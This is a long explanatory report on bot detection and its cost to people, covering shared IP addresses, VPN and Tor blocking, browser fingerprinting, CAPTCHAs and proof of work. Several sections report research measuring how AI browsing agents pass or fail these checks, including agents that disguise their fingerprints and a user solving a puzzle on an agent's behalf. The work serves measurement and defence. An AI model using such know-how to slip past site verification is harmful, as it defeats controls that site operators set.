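Cloudflare's customers rate-limited carrier-shared addresses three times as often as unshared ones, although the shared addresses showed no more sign of bots. Cloudflare classed 4.8% of requests from the median shared address as automated, against 4.7% for the median unshared address. The mean was higher for unshared addresses (13.1%, against 7%) because some of them carry only bots. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* (Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation, reported that shared addresses also generate 16 times as many requests, which would trip a simple cap even if every visitor were a person.

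Giotsas and Fayed conclude that Cloudflare's bot score is not biased against shared addresses and that the harm comes from the rules customers write. The conclusion about customers' rules is well supported, but the one about the score rests on comparing Cloudflare's scores with one another, and nobody knows how many of the requests scored as automated came from people. The three-to-one ratio counts addresses rather than people, and limiting one address can hold up hundreds of people at once.

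The burden falls unevenly across countries. Brazil, India and the United States have the most carrier-shared addresses in absolute terms, but the share of a country's addresses that are carrier-shared is highest in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African providers also put more customers behind each shared address. This is largely because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, before much of the world was online. Cloudflare did not break down rate limiting by country, so the regional effect is a reasonable inference from where the shared addresses are.

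Site owners could allow more requests from addresses they know to be shared, and Cloudflare is working on this with its customers. But a bot behind such an address would get the same allowance. Some VPN traffic would too, because most of the model's mistakes are VPN addresses classified as carrier-shared.

People in this position have little recourse. Johannes Müller Aguilar wrote on NANOG (2025), a mailing list for network operators, that customers on addresses his network announced had been getting CAPTCHAs on Cloudflare-protected sites for about a month. Cloudflare's own statistics classed over 80% of the traffic from some of those addresses as human. Cloudflare's support staff referred him to the sites, which referred him back to Cloudflare. This is one operator's account, though another member of the list reported the same thing on home broadband.

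### VPN and Tor users

VPN users share addresses by choice. A VPN sends its customers' traffic through its own servers, so websites see the server's address instead of the customer's. People use VPNs for privacy, for work or to get round censorship. Spammers and scrapers use them too, and the address's reputation reflects the behaviour of everyone who shares it.

How badly this affects someone depends on the VPN. In *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017) checked VPN addresses against commercial blacklists. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, at least one blacklist contained 69% of the addresses of HMA, a commercial VPN, but only 9% of those of VPNGate, a volunteer-run service.

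Sites do not always refuse visitors from blacklisted addresses. *Measuring the Accessibility of Popular Websites While Using Mullvad VPN* (Biazin do Nascimento and Roos, 2021) compared visits through a privacy-focused VPN with visits over a home connection. The study found no significant difference on the home pages of 3,000 popular sites. When it tested inner pages on 1,000 of those sites, it did find some blocking, including on health and government sites. The two visits to each inner page were two to three hours apart, so some differences may have had other causes. Still, the result suggests that the Bamberg study, which looked only at home pages, understates how often sites refuse visitors.

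Tor is a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through three relays, so a website sees only the address of the last one, the exit. Many people share each exit, and the list of exits is public, so a site can easily block all Tor users. Some blacklists include every exit by policy, and Singh and colleagues found that two of these listed new relays within three hours. A site that uses such a list to block visitors wrongly blocks everyone who comes through Tor, however they behave.

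In the first large measurement of Tor blocking, *Do You See What I See?*, Khattak, Fifield and colleagues (2016) requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular sites through each of about 900 Tor exits and compared the responses with those on an ordinary connection. At least 3.67% of the sites refused Tor users or gave them a CAPTCHA. About 20 sites blocked more than half of the exits, which suggests a policy against Tor or a blacklist. About 60 blocked fewer than a quarter, which looks more like a reaction to abuse from particular exits. The researchers expected old, busy exits to be blocked most, but with a few exceptions they found no significant effect. Google's home page always loaded, but a search failed through 23% to 40% of the exits.

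Later studies found much more blocking, partly because their methods were more thorough. The 2016 study relied on error codes, so it missed sites that send a block page with a success code. Singh and colleagues also compared screenshots, and estimated that about 20% of sites discriminate against Tor. Pingle and Roos repeated the test in 2021, using a Dutch home connection for comparison. In *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, they reported discrimination on 25.8% of home pages, and on 31.7% of sites when they included up to three inner pages. Shopping and finance sites discriminated most, with about 40% blocking every exit in the test.

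These figures may overstate what a person using Tor encounters. Pingle and Roos used an automated copy of Chrome rather than the Tor Browser that most Tor users have, so some sites may have reacted to the combination of automation and a Tor address. The Tor Project's *CAPTCHA Monitoring Project Updates & Findings* (2020) reported few CAPTCHAs on Cloudflare-protected sites for an unmodified Tor Browser, unless a site's owner had chosen to block Tor exits.

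The newest evidence comes from ReporTor, a 2026 study that collected 119 reports of problems from Tor Browser users. By Lantern's summary, 14% of the reports involved CAPTCHAs, inaccessible pages or both. People who file reports are not a random sample, so this is not the share of visits that go wrong. Some users got CAPTCHAs that kept repeating, and others got broken ones that permanently locked them out of the site. Another 17% of the reports concerned broken content. The researchers investigated these and found several sites that returned a "forbidden" error in Tor Browser but loaded normally in Firefox.

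## Browser fingerprints

Once a page has loaded, its code can examine the browser, which reveals far more than the address and headers do. Fayolle trained a model to name the software behind each visit. It was right 93% of the time from browser properties alone, more often than from the address and the opening message combined. But a browser fingerprint describes a computer and its software, so it can expose an agent that runs on an unusual machine, such as a provider's server, but is much weaker evidence about an agent on its user's own laptop. Browsers that hide or alter these properties to protect people from tracking can also look like bots.

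### What page code reads and how detectors test it

Page code can read many properties directly from the browser, including the screen size, time zone, preferred languages and number of processor cores. Sites have ordinary uses for some of these, such as fitting a page to a phone. The code has to infer other properties from tests. It can check whether a computer has a certain font by laying out text in that font and measuring the width. It can get information about the graphics hardware by having the browser draw a hidden picture and reading back the pixels, which differ slightly between graphics chips, drivers and sets of fonts.

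Detection companies read a wide range of browser properties. Gundelach and colleagues examined the scripts on sites that refused even automated browsers with a visible window. On 303 of these sites, Cloudflare's scripts read all eight kinds of property the researchers tracked: two kinds of graphics output, audio, speech, fonts, screen dimensions, permissions and plugins. The scripts also checked for an average of 13 traces of automation software. HUMAN's scripts read all eight kinds and checked for seven traces, while DataDome's read six kinds and checked for four. The researchers had less data on these two companies, with 13 sites for HUMAN and 41 for DataDome.

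A detector can look for known signs of automation, such as the setting that shows a program is controlling the browser or the recognisable objects that some automation programs leave in the page. Fayolle could recognise ordinary scripted browsers from the setting alone. A detector can also recognise a combination of properties it has seen from a bot before. Detectors' lists of these signs and combinations aren't always kept up to date. Gundelach and colleagues found that 32% of the sites whose code they could observe still checked for PhantomJS and 31% for NightmareJS, two automation programs that have been discontinued.

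A detector can also check whether the properties agree with one another. If a browser identifies its device as an iPhone but reports no touchscreen, at least one of those answers is false, because every iPhone has a touchscreen. This check can catch a bot that the detector has never seen before. But it only works if something has altered the browser's answers, and an agent running locally in its user's own Chrome has no need to alter them.

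### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested how much these properties reveal about AI agents. The tasks on their test website were booking a flight, shopping for a product and replying in a forum. Seven agents each completed 1,000 runs, split across the three tasks, and 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. Atlas (OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent), Claude for Chrome, Comet and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern ran on the researchers' Mac laptop, Windows laptop and Linux desktop. ChatGPT's cloud agent and Meta's Manus ran on their providers' servers.

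The site recorded 418 features of each browser and 50 features of how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The table shows how much the browser fingerprints varied.

| Visitor | Ran on | Different fingerprints | Share of runs with the most common one | Fingerprints shared with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Researchers' computers | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Claude for Chrome | Researchers' computers | 2 | 50% | 2 |
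| Browser Use | Researchers' computers | 4 | 41% | 2 |
| Comet | Researchers' computers | 2 | 51% | 0 |
| Skyvern | Researchers' computers | 2 | 51% | 0 |
| ChatGPT's cloud agent | Provider's servers | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Manus | Provider's servers | 5 | 97% | 0 |
| Students | Their own computers | 57 | 12.5% | 0 |

The researchers used 80% of the runs to train a model that sorted visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They tested it on the remaining 20% and reported its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For any class, precision is the share of visits the model assigned to it that belonged there, and recall is the share of the class's visits that the model found.

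F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Claude made 150 visits, and the model labelled 100 visits as Claude's and was right about 90 of them. Its precision would be 90%, its recall 60% and its F1 score 0.72 out of a possible 1.

Using browser properties alone, the model had an average F1 score of 0.82 across the eight classes, compared with 0.999 using behavioural signals alone. Most of the fingerprint errors came from Atlas, Claude and Browser Use, which had identical fingerprints on the researchers' Mac because all three ran in an ordinary Chromium-based browser on the same machine. Every Atlas run took place on that Mac, but only half of Claude's did, so the model learned to label the shared fingerprint as Atlas and misclassified the other two agents. A better model could not have fixed this, because the visits were identical in every browser property it had.

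So the score of 0.82 mainly reflects how well the model told agents from one another, and is little help in judging how well it would tell agents from people on a live site. None of the students shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had used different computers from the agents, so the model could tell them apart by their machines. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against taking this result as evidence that people and agents wouldn't overlap in practice.

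The researchers' Mac was an M1 MacBook Air, a common laptop, so a student with the same model and similar settings might well have matched three of the agents. This is plausible because the students' most common fingerprint appeared in about 68 runs, one-eighth of their total. Each student was asked to do only nine runs, so several students must have shared that fingerprint.

Outside a laboratory, Claude for Chrome runs on its users' computers, so its fingerprints vary as much as theirs. A site that blocked one of these fingerprints would also block everyone with the same kind of computer and browser, including people who have never used an agent. The distance between people and such an agent, as used in the limit described earlier, is therefore close to zero for fingerprints, unless the agent leaves some trace of its own in the browser.

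Comet did leave such a trace, because its text measurements on the Mac differed from those of the other agents. But people also use Comet by hand. The study didn't test whether the measurements change when the agent takes over. If they don't, a site can use them to identify the browser but not to tell whether a person or the agent is using it.

The cloud agents were easier to recognise. ChatGPT's agent always reported 13 processor cores, a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and Calibri as its only font, whether it identified its computer as a Mac or a Linux machine. Fayolle measured the same core count and screen size. Manus reported six cores and no installed fonts. Few people's computers would match either description, so a site could block these combinations without wrongly blocking many people. However, the provider can change them at any time, and ChatGPT's agent produced seven different fingerprints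 during the study.

Fayolle's results look better for detection. The local agents and the people used the same two Linux laptops, yet the model needed only browser properties to tell almost all the agents and people apart, confusing only two modes of one cloud agent. One useful clue was the browser's permission settings, such as whether a site may send notifications, although Claude's settings were close to those in the human visits. But all the human visits came from the researchers on those two laptops, so the model may partly have learned how they had set up their browsers. Fayolle cautions that the results may not hold for other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

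### Bots that alter their fingerprints

The consistency check dates from earlier efforts to detect scripted bots that disguise themselves. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues bought traffic from 20 services that advertised realistic visitors. Dishonest publishers use such services to inflate the apparent audience for their advertisements. The researchers gave each service its own secret address on a test site, so they knew that every visit to that address came from a bot. The site ran two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD.

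Between September and November 2023, the bot services sent 507,080 requests. The detectors DataDome and BotD missed 44.6% and 52.9% of them, though they advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5% at the time. DataDome missed 2.6% of one service's requests and 97% of another's. The services sold these bots as able to pass for people, so the detectors would probably have caught a larger share of an ordinary mix of bots.

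Many of the altered fingerprints contained contradictions. The researchers counted 12 screen resolutions for real iPhones, but visitors claiming to be iPhones reported 83. Some visitors also reported different processor types across requests with the same cookie, although a real device's processor stays the same.

Venugopalan and colleagues turned these contradictions into rules. For each pair of related properties, such as device model and screen resolution, they counted how many different values of one appeared with each value of the other. Each real device model comes in few configurations, so an unusually high count suggested that bots were making values up. The researchers then picked out the impossible pairs and wrote a rule for each.

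| Detection rate | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.4% | 47.1% |
| With rules about a single visit | 76.0% | 70.3% |
| With rules about changes between visits | 56.5% | 48.1% |
| With both kinds of rule | 76.9% | 70.9% |

Together, the two kinds of rule cut the number of missed requests by 48% for DataDome and 45% for BotD. When the researchers wrote the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest, the detection rate fell by less than half a percentage point, so the rules also worked on requests that weren't used to write them. But the test requests came from the same 20 services, so this doesn't show how well the rules would detect other bots.

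Venugopalan and colleagues shared another secret address with students at their university to find out how often the rules flagged people. The rules flagged 3.16% of the 2,206 requests from students, or about 70. The researchers think the likely cause was students trying out software that changes the User-Agent header.

The bots in this experiment were not AI agents, but later studies found the same weakness in agents that disguise themselves. Fayolle found that one open-source agent sent an outdated browser version in its headers, while page code could still read the real one. In Wang and colleagues' study, Skyvern replaced some of the values that the researchers' Mac would have reported, which helped distinguish it from the other agents. For example, it reported a New York time zone, while the others on the same laptop reported Los Angeles.

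Consistency rules cannot catch a false fingerprint that contains no contradiction. Vastel's *Fingerprint harvesting in the bot ecosystem* reports that some services now collect the fingerprints of real browsers so that bots can reuse them. Local agents are even harder to catch, because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use reported the actual properties of the computer they were running on. Any consistency rule that flagged such an accurate fingerprint would also flag the person who owns the computer.

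### When privacy features look like disguise

Advertisers and other trackers read many of the same browser properties as bot detectors, but they use them to recognise a person from one site to the next. A person's time zone, fonts and screen size can form a combination rare enough to make this possible. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* points out that this works even when someone blocks cookies or browses in private mode. A browser that hides these properties from trackers therefore usually hides them from bot detectors too.

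Mozilla has responded by making Firefox users look alike. According to the *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), Firefox now standardises the number of processor cores, the screen size and the touch support that it reports, which reduced the share of users with a unique fingerprint from about 35% to 20%. The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that Firefox 151 also makes the results of the hidden-picture test uniform for all users by default.

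Detectors have less evidence when browsers report standard values. A cloud agent would be harder to recognise if its browser reported a standard number of cores instead of 13. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study have not yet benefited, because they all used Chromium-based browsers, which still reported the agents' unusual values.

The larger risk to people is that a consistency check may mistake a privacy feature's deliberately false information for a bot's disguise. Venugopalan and colleagues tested this with several privacy tools. Their rules flagged every request from Tor Browser because its time zone did not match the location of the Tor exit. Tor Browser reports the same time zone for all users, while the exit can be anywhere.

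Brave, another privacy-focused browser, changes several of the properties it reports, including the amount of memory and the number of cores. The values were plausible within each visit, so Brave passed the rules that check a single visit. But it kept its cookies while the values changed, which broke some of the rules that compare visits. Those rules add less than one percentage point to either detector's detection rate when a site already uses the others, so a site could drop them to avoid flagging Brave's users and lose almost no detection.

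The commercial detectors gave different results for both browsers. DataDome flagged all the Tor requests and 41% of the Brave requests, while BotD flagged none from either. DataDome began to flag Brave only after about ten requests from each device. The repeated test visits may have contributed to the flagging, so the 41% may not apply to someone who opens a page or two.

The rules flagged no requests from Safari, or from Chrome with either of two ad blockers that together have more than 80 million users. These privacy tools block requests to trackers without changing what the browser reports about itself.

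Venugopalan and colleagues conclude that detection and privacy can mostly coexist. Changing even a single property hinders a tracker, which has to recognise one particular person, but a detector only has to decide whether a visitor is a bot and can use the properties that remain. This argument is sound for tools that change a few properties and keep them plausible. But the researchers acknowledge that their rules could flag more people if Brave altered more properties, and that the most robust improvement to detection, reading hardware traits that nobody can change, would threaten privacy. Their tests of privacy tools did not include Firefox, which now standardises far more than it did then.

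The tests did not include a VPN either. One of the published rules treats a German IP address with a Los Angeles time zone as impossible, and another does the same for a Californian address with a Shanghai time zone. Someone in Los Angeles using a German VPN server would match the first, and a visitor to California from Shanghai whose laptop is still set to home time could match the second. Both combinations are common enough among real people that a site should not treat them as proof of a bot.

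The researchers consider these errors tolerable because Tor and Brave each have about 1% of users or fewer, and because a site can show a CAPTCHA instead of blocking. The site could then store the result in a cookie so that the person doesn't have to solve another CAPTCHA on the next visit. But many people who use privacy tools also delete their cookies, which would erase the record that they had passed. Tor Browser deletes cookies at the end of each session, and Firefox 151 added a button that clears all the data from a private session in one click.

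## CAPTCHAs and invisible challenges

A site that suspects a visitor is a program can use a challenge to gather more evidence before blocking. A person who is wrongly suspected but passes the challenge loses a few seconds instead of the whole visit. Challenges work only while people pass them much more often than software does, and AI agents have narrowed that gap.

### How each kind of challenge works

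A CAPTCHA shows the visitor a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, choosing the pictures that contain a bus or sliding a piece into a gap. It assumes that software cannot solve the puzzle, or cannot do so cheaply. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic: a site sets a task that is easy for a person but demanding for a program, which makes it expensive to register accounts or copy pages at machine speed.

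An invisible challenge runs a script that checks whether the browser can run code, reads parts of the browser fingerprint and looks for traces of automation. Cloudflare's Turnstile works mainly in this way. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 also uses cursor movements, cookies and browsing history to produce a score, and the site chooses the threshold. Both depend on automated browsers leaving detectable signs.

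In a proof-of-work challenge, the site sends the browser a piece of random text. The browser has to find a number that, when combined with the text and put through a standard scrambling function, gives a result starting with a required count of zeros. There is no known shortcut, so the browser tries one number after another. The site can check the answer with a single calculation. If the result has to start with *n* zeros in binary, the browser needs 2ⁿ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. Proof of work is meant to deter people who want millions of pages, because work that one visitor barely notices should add up to too much computing at that scale, but it does not test whether the visitor is a person.

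AI agents weaken all three assumptions. An agent whose language model can interpret screenshots can attempt the puzzle. A local agent running in its user's own Chrome uses a real browser, so a check for fake browsers finds little. An agent that books one flight does the calculation only a few times, as its user would have.

A local agent can also leave the puzzle to its user, who may be sitting at the same screen. The site would then correctly detect that a person solved the puzzle, but the agent could carry out the rest of the visit.

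### One test of all three

In early 2026 Fayolle put several defences on separate copies of a test website. To get through, most visitors had to load the page and submit a form containing a code from it. Fayolle ran the six agents in 16 combinations of agent, settings and language model. The table shows how many visitors of each kind got through four of the defences: Prosopo (a CAPTCHA), Turnstile, reCAPTCHA v3 and Anubis (a free proof-of-work program).

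| Visitor | Prosopo puzzle | Turnstile | reCAPTCHA v3 | Anubis proof of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | All | All | All | All |
| Scripted bots without a browser | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Scripted bots that control a browser | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| AI agents | 4 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Every agent passed the proof-of-work check, which stopped only programs that could not run the page's code. When Fayolle used it with the puzzle and two simpler rules, the same four agent combinations got through as with the puzzle alone, so proof of work did not help block agents.

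Turnstile stopped all the scripted bots but let through most of the agents. One of the two agents it stopped was ChatGPT's cloud agent, which had solved the Prosopo puzzle. Turnstile never explicitly refused it but left it waiting indefinitely on the verification page. At least four of the six agent combinations that failed reCAPTCHA v3 had anti-detection features switched on.

The puzzle stopped the most agents, though not always because they misunderstood it. Claude for Chrome passed every defence in the study when it used the Sonnet 4.5 model. When it used Opus 4.5, it found the right place to click on the puzzle but failed to click it. Better mouse control would fix that, so this kind of failure gives a site little lasting protection.

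The 16 combinations come from only six agents, so the fractions are not detection rates for agents in general. The only people tested were the researchers, so their perfect record does not show how often people in general would be wrongly blocked.

### Roundtable's two benchmarks

Roundtable, which sells the Proof of Human detector, has run two comparisons of bot detection systems. The earlier one, mentioned above, covered five tasks, including a sign-up form and a product review. Three kinds of bot each ran every task ten times, giving 150 sessions per detection system. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, another widely used challenge service, came closest to Roundtable's own product. FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile came last. Roundtable attributes the difference to behavioural signals, since the bottom two rely mainly on device and network signals.

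Those totals combine AI agents with much simpler bots, so they do not show how many agents each system caught. The scoring also favored hCaptcha. Roundtable counted a session as detected whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent did not solve it. Many agents refused to try, and Roundtable did not press them to, though it notes that most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they tried.

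The company's October 2026 benchmark tested three AI agents and two scripted bots against five detection systems, with 20 trials for each pairing. Turnstile caught none of the agents' runs, and hCaptcha caught between 0% and 16%, depending on the agent. Both caught 95% to 100% of the scripted bots' runs. One would expect this difference from checks that look for signs of automation software.

Twenty trials is a small number, but Turnstile caught none of these agents' 60 runs in total. If its true detection rate were 5%, the chance of that would be less than one in 20. The result also agrees with Fayolle's finding that Turnstile stopped scripted bots and admitted most agents.

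reCAPTCHA v3 produced the opposite pattern in October. It caught 72% to 100% of the agents' runs, depending on the agent, but none of the runs by one disguised scripted bot. This is surprising, because in Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, the company had written that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers. Google may have changed its model since then, or the two tests may have used different agents or thresholds.

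A detector that misses a scripted bot but catches agents is probably responding to something other than automation. reCAPTCHA v3 may treat browsers with no cookies or history as suspicious, which would include an agent's newly installed browser. If so, people who regularly clear their cookies would also look suspicious, while a local agent in a browser its user has had for years would look less so.

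Roundtable has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors miss agents. Every visitor in the October test was automated, as in the earlier benchmark, so the detection rates do not show how many people the same settings would have stopped.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a comparison by another vendor, Resemble AI. Six competing products caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of agents, while Resemble's own caught at least 98.8%. Resemble published neither the sample size nor the error rate on people. Its results and Roundtable's both indicate that many products miss agents, but neither test shows that a product can catch agents without blocking people.

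### Puzzles that agents still fail

Researchers keep designing puzzles that are hard for AI. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, where they had to click, drag and submit their answers. The table shows the success rates of the four strongest models.

| Model | Basic puzzles | Basic puzzles on a cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
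|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |

Three of these four models solved every distorted-text CAPTCHA, the oldest kind, and the fourth solved 98%. Clicking a series of icons in the correct order was much harder, and even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 56% of the time.

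The last column covers eight kinds of puzzle for which the page recorded clicks, drags and intermediate steps. It rejected a correct answer if the recorded actions did not fit the way a visitor should solve the puzzle. Without this check, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 88% success rate on the same eight kinds, so the check removed nearly three-quarters of its successes.

In a summary of *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Roundtable writes that AI systems now match human answers on many tasks but reach them by measurably different processes. A site could therefore keep a puzzle that software can solve and judge visitors by their behaviour while solving it. A person who moves the mouse unusually, or uses assistive technology instead of a mouse, could then give the right answer and still fail.

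Results also vary widely between collections of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 90% of the basic puzzles in the test by Song and colleagues, solved between 2.8% and 25.9% of the puzzles in five other collections, according to *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). On one of these, which tests spatial reasoning, the larger of the two models the report introduces had the best score, 48.6%. A site owner who reads that AI can or cannot solve CAPTCHAs needs to know which CAPTCHAs were tested and how the test let the model see and click.

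The 2.8% came from puzzles that their designers describe in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026). People with a background in computing solved 98.8% of these at the first attempt, but eight people without that background solved only 85.2%. So even a puzzle that separates people from that model very well may wrongly turn away a noticeable share of ordinary visitors unless it gives them another try.

More tries help software too. *Robot Visions* (2026) tested free image-recognition software on Google's reCAPTCHA picture puzzles. The software solved 58.0% of one type and 43.5% of the other, but passed 92.6% of 500 complete sessions on the live service, presumably because reCAPTCHA offers another puzzle after a failure.

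Suppose a person solves 88% of puzzles, software solves 50%, and each attempt is independent. The table shows what happens when a site allows more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | People refused | Software admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 87.5% |

A site that allows one attempt at the puzzle blocks about one person in eight. If it allows three, it blocks almost no people but lets in most of the software. A harder puzzle helps only if it lowers the software's success rate much more than it lowers people's.

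The newest models have had mixed results with CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, September 2026) describes an Anthropic report in which one of the company's most powerful Claude models failed to pick the odd shape out of a set. It kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. Zheng (2026) reports in *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* that, the same month, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI showed the company's GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. One of Schneier's readers, who had worked for years in biology, wrote that he was stuck on the fourth level because he could not work out which squares the game counted as vegetables.

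An agent may also stop at a CAPTCHA it could solve. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on spatial puzzles, with instructions saying that the user had authorised them to solve the puzzles. The researchers also had a reply ready for any Claude model that still stopped to ask, explaining that the puzzle was part of a test and protected no real website. This caution helps a site only as long as developers build it in, which the site can't control, and a user can still solve the puzzle for the agent.

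### Making attacks expensive

hCaptcha rejects the idea that better AI makes puzzles useless. hCaptcha (2026) argues that a puzzle does not have to stop every program as long as it slows attackers down and raises their costs. The company uses many kinds of puzzle at once, and replaces or changes any kind that software begins to solve. It also expects small differences between human and machine perception to remain useful for years, including in tasks that take people only a few seconds.

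hCaptcha's main evidence is that sites regularly see total attack volume fall by 70% to 90% after they adopt its enterprise service, even if they already used other defences. It says puzzles matter most against attackers who spread their requests over millions of home internet addresses, using each only once or a few times a day. No single address then sends enough requests to look suspicious, so a filter based on addresses misses most of the traffic.

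This is plausible, but the figure is not a detection rate. It comes from the company that sells the service. Because the service combines puzzles with hidden checks, the puzzles may account for only part of the drop. Sites also tend to buy protection when attacks are unusually heavy, and some of those attacks would have subsided anyway. If an agent passed for a person, hCaptcha would probably not count its visit as an attack. hCaptcha also doesn't report how many people gave up when shown a puzzle.

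hCaptcha's figures can be right at the same time as Roundtable's. A thief who tries a million stolen passwords has to solve puzzles again and again, so even a small cost per puzzle, or a modest failure rate, adds up. An agent that places one order solves one or two. Raising costs therefore works against volume and does little against individual agents, which suits a site that wants to stop password attacks and does not mind shopping assistants. It does not suit a site that wants no agents at all.

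The same reasoning applies even more strongly to proof of work, because its cost is easy to calculate. Suppose each page requires two seconds of computing, and a rented processor costs five cents an hour. A scraper would need about 556 hours of processor time for a million pages, at a cost of roughly $28. That might deter a careless operator who copies whole sites for little return, but not a company that values the data. An agent that opens ten pages needs 20 seconds of processor time, which costs a small fraction of a cent, almost certainly less than the cost of the language model that chooses its clicks.

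If the site raised the difficulty a hundredfold, the scraper would pay about $2,800, but every person would wait more than three minutes for each page. A site can reduce the waiting by requiring the calculation only once per visit, but then a scraper needs fewer calculations too. Fayolle notes that Anubis's own documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

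### What challenges cost people

*The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. Some of these go to bots, and many take a person no effort. But if just one in a hundred delayed a person by three seconds, people would lose about 63,000 hours a day.

Puzzles take longer, and the fastest results come from people who are probably better at them than average. In *VIPER Strike* (2026), ten university students and staff aged 20 to 35 solved puzzles from four commercial services. They took 6.6 to 7.8 seconds on average, and even they failed 4.6% to 12.4% of the puzzles. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which promotes its own faster alternative, reports that people with normal eyesight took an average of 13.3 seconds to complete reCAPTCHA.

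If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a million people and gives each of those 10,000 a 13-second puzzle, they lose about 36 hours in total. If 12% fail the first time, 1,200 people have to try again or leave. This does much less harm than blocking all 10,000, which is the best argument for challenges. But the harm falls more heavily on some people, and some cannot pass however many times they try.

Puzzles that resist AI better also take people longer. The ones in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* took people with a computing background 31.1 seconds on average, and the slowest type, which involves judging a three-dimensional viewpoint, took two minutes. These people had no time limit, and a site that set one would have refused more of them. In *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), 23 people had one minute to solve each of a set of puzzles from real web applications. Most failed at the first attempt, and some needed more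 than three. The participants often made the same mistakes as language models, so a wrong answer on those puzzles was weak evidence that the visitor was a program.

People with poor eyesight do much worse. In *ThermoCAPTCHA*, participants who needed glasses got 71% of their reCAPTCHA attempts right while wearing them and 48% without. Blind people cannot solve a picture puzzle at all, so a site that offers no alternative shuts them out.

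The usual alternative is a sound recording that the listener has to interpret or type out. Speech recognition has made ordinary recordings easy for software, so designers are looking for sounds that people and software process differently. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026), a November study, tested puzzles of this kind on 50 adults. Median completion times were 28.6 seconds for one version and 51.1 for the other, roughly four to seven times as long as the young volunteers took on commercial picture puzzles. All 50 were native English speakers from English-speaking countries, so people listening in a second language might take longer or fail more often.

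A deafblind person can use neither a visual CAPTCHA nor its audio alternative. Many deafblind people read web pages through a braille display, a device that raises small pins to form the text, but a CAPTCHA that provided its answer as text would also reveal it to any program. A site that relies on these puzzles therefore needs another way to admit deafblind people, such as an account it already trusts or a human helper.

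Invisible challenges and proof of work avoid this problem because they require neither sight nor hearing. Cloudflare has also redesigned Turnstile and its full-page checks to meet AAA, the strictest level of the web's accessibility guidelines. But a clear, readable page does not change who passes the check, and for people with rare browsers it may repeat without ever letting them in.

How long a proof-of-work challenge takes depends on the visitor's device. The home page of Cap (2026), a free system that combines proof of work with browser checks, gives sample results in which desktop browsers passed in 1.7 to 2.1 seconds, an iPhone in 2.4 and an Android phone in 3.2. These are the vendor's illustrations, and an old, cheap phone could be much slower. In another sample, a browser with an extension that blocks fingerprinting gets a harder puzzle, so the user's device has to do more work because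 of a privacy tool.

Some visitors also wait much longer than the average. In the simplest form of proof of work, the browser tries possible answers until one works, and about one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of attempts. If a laptop takes two seconds on average, one visit in 20 takes more than six. A phone that is five times slower takes ten seconds on average, and more than half a minute on one visit in 20. Some systems set several smaller calculations to make the times more consistent, but the phone still takes five times as long on average. The operator of a large scraper can choose fast hardware. Each extra zero bit the site requires doubles both the scraper's bill and the wait for the person with the slow phone.

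## People locked out because their browser is unusual

An invisible challenge can fail the same browser every time, locking its user out of the site, whereas a slow phone eventually finishes a proof-of-work challenge. This happens mostly to people with uncommon browsers, privacy tools or operating systems. The best-documented case is Pale Moon, a browser that split from Firefox and has its own engine (the software that turns a page's code into what appears on screen). Much of the evidence comes from Pale Moon's forum, where users are angry and often assume malice, but Cloudflare's staff replied there in detail and confirmed several of the technical causes.

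### The verification loops

Cloudflare's challenge normally runs for a few seconds and then lets the visitor in. In a verification loop, it repeatedly fails and restarts. Hale reports in *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* that such complaints date back to 2015.

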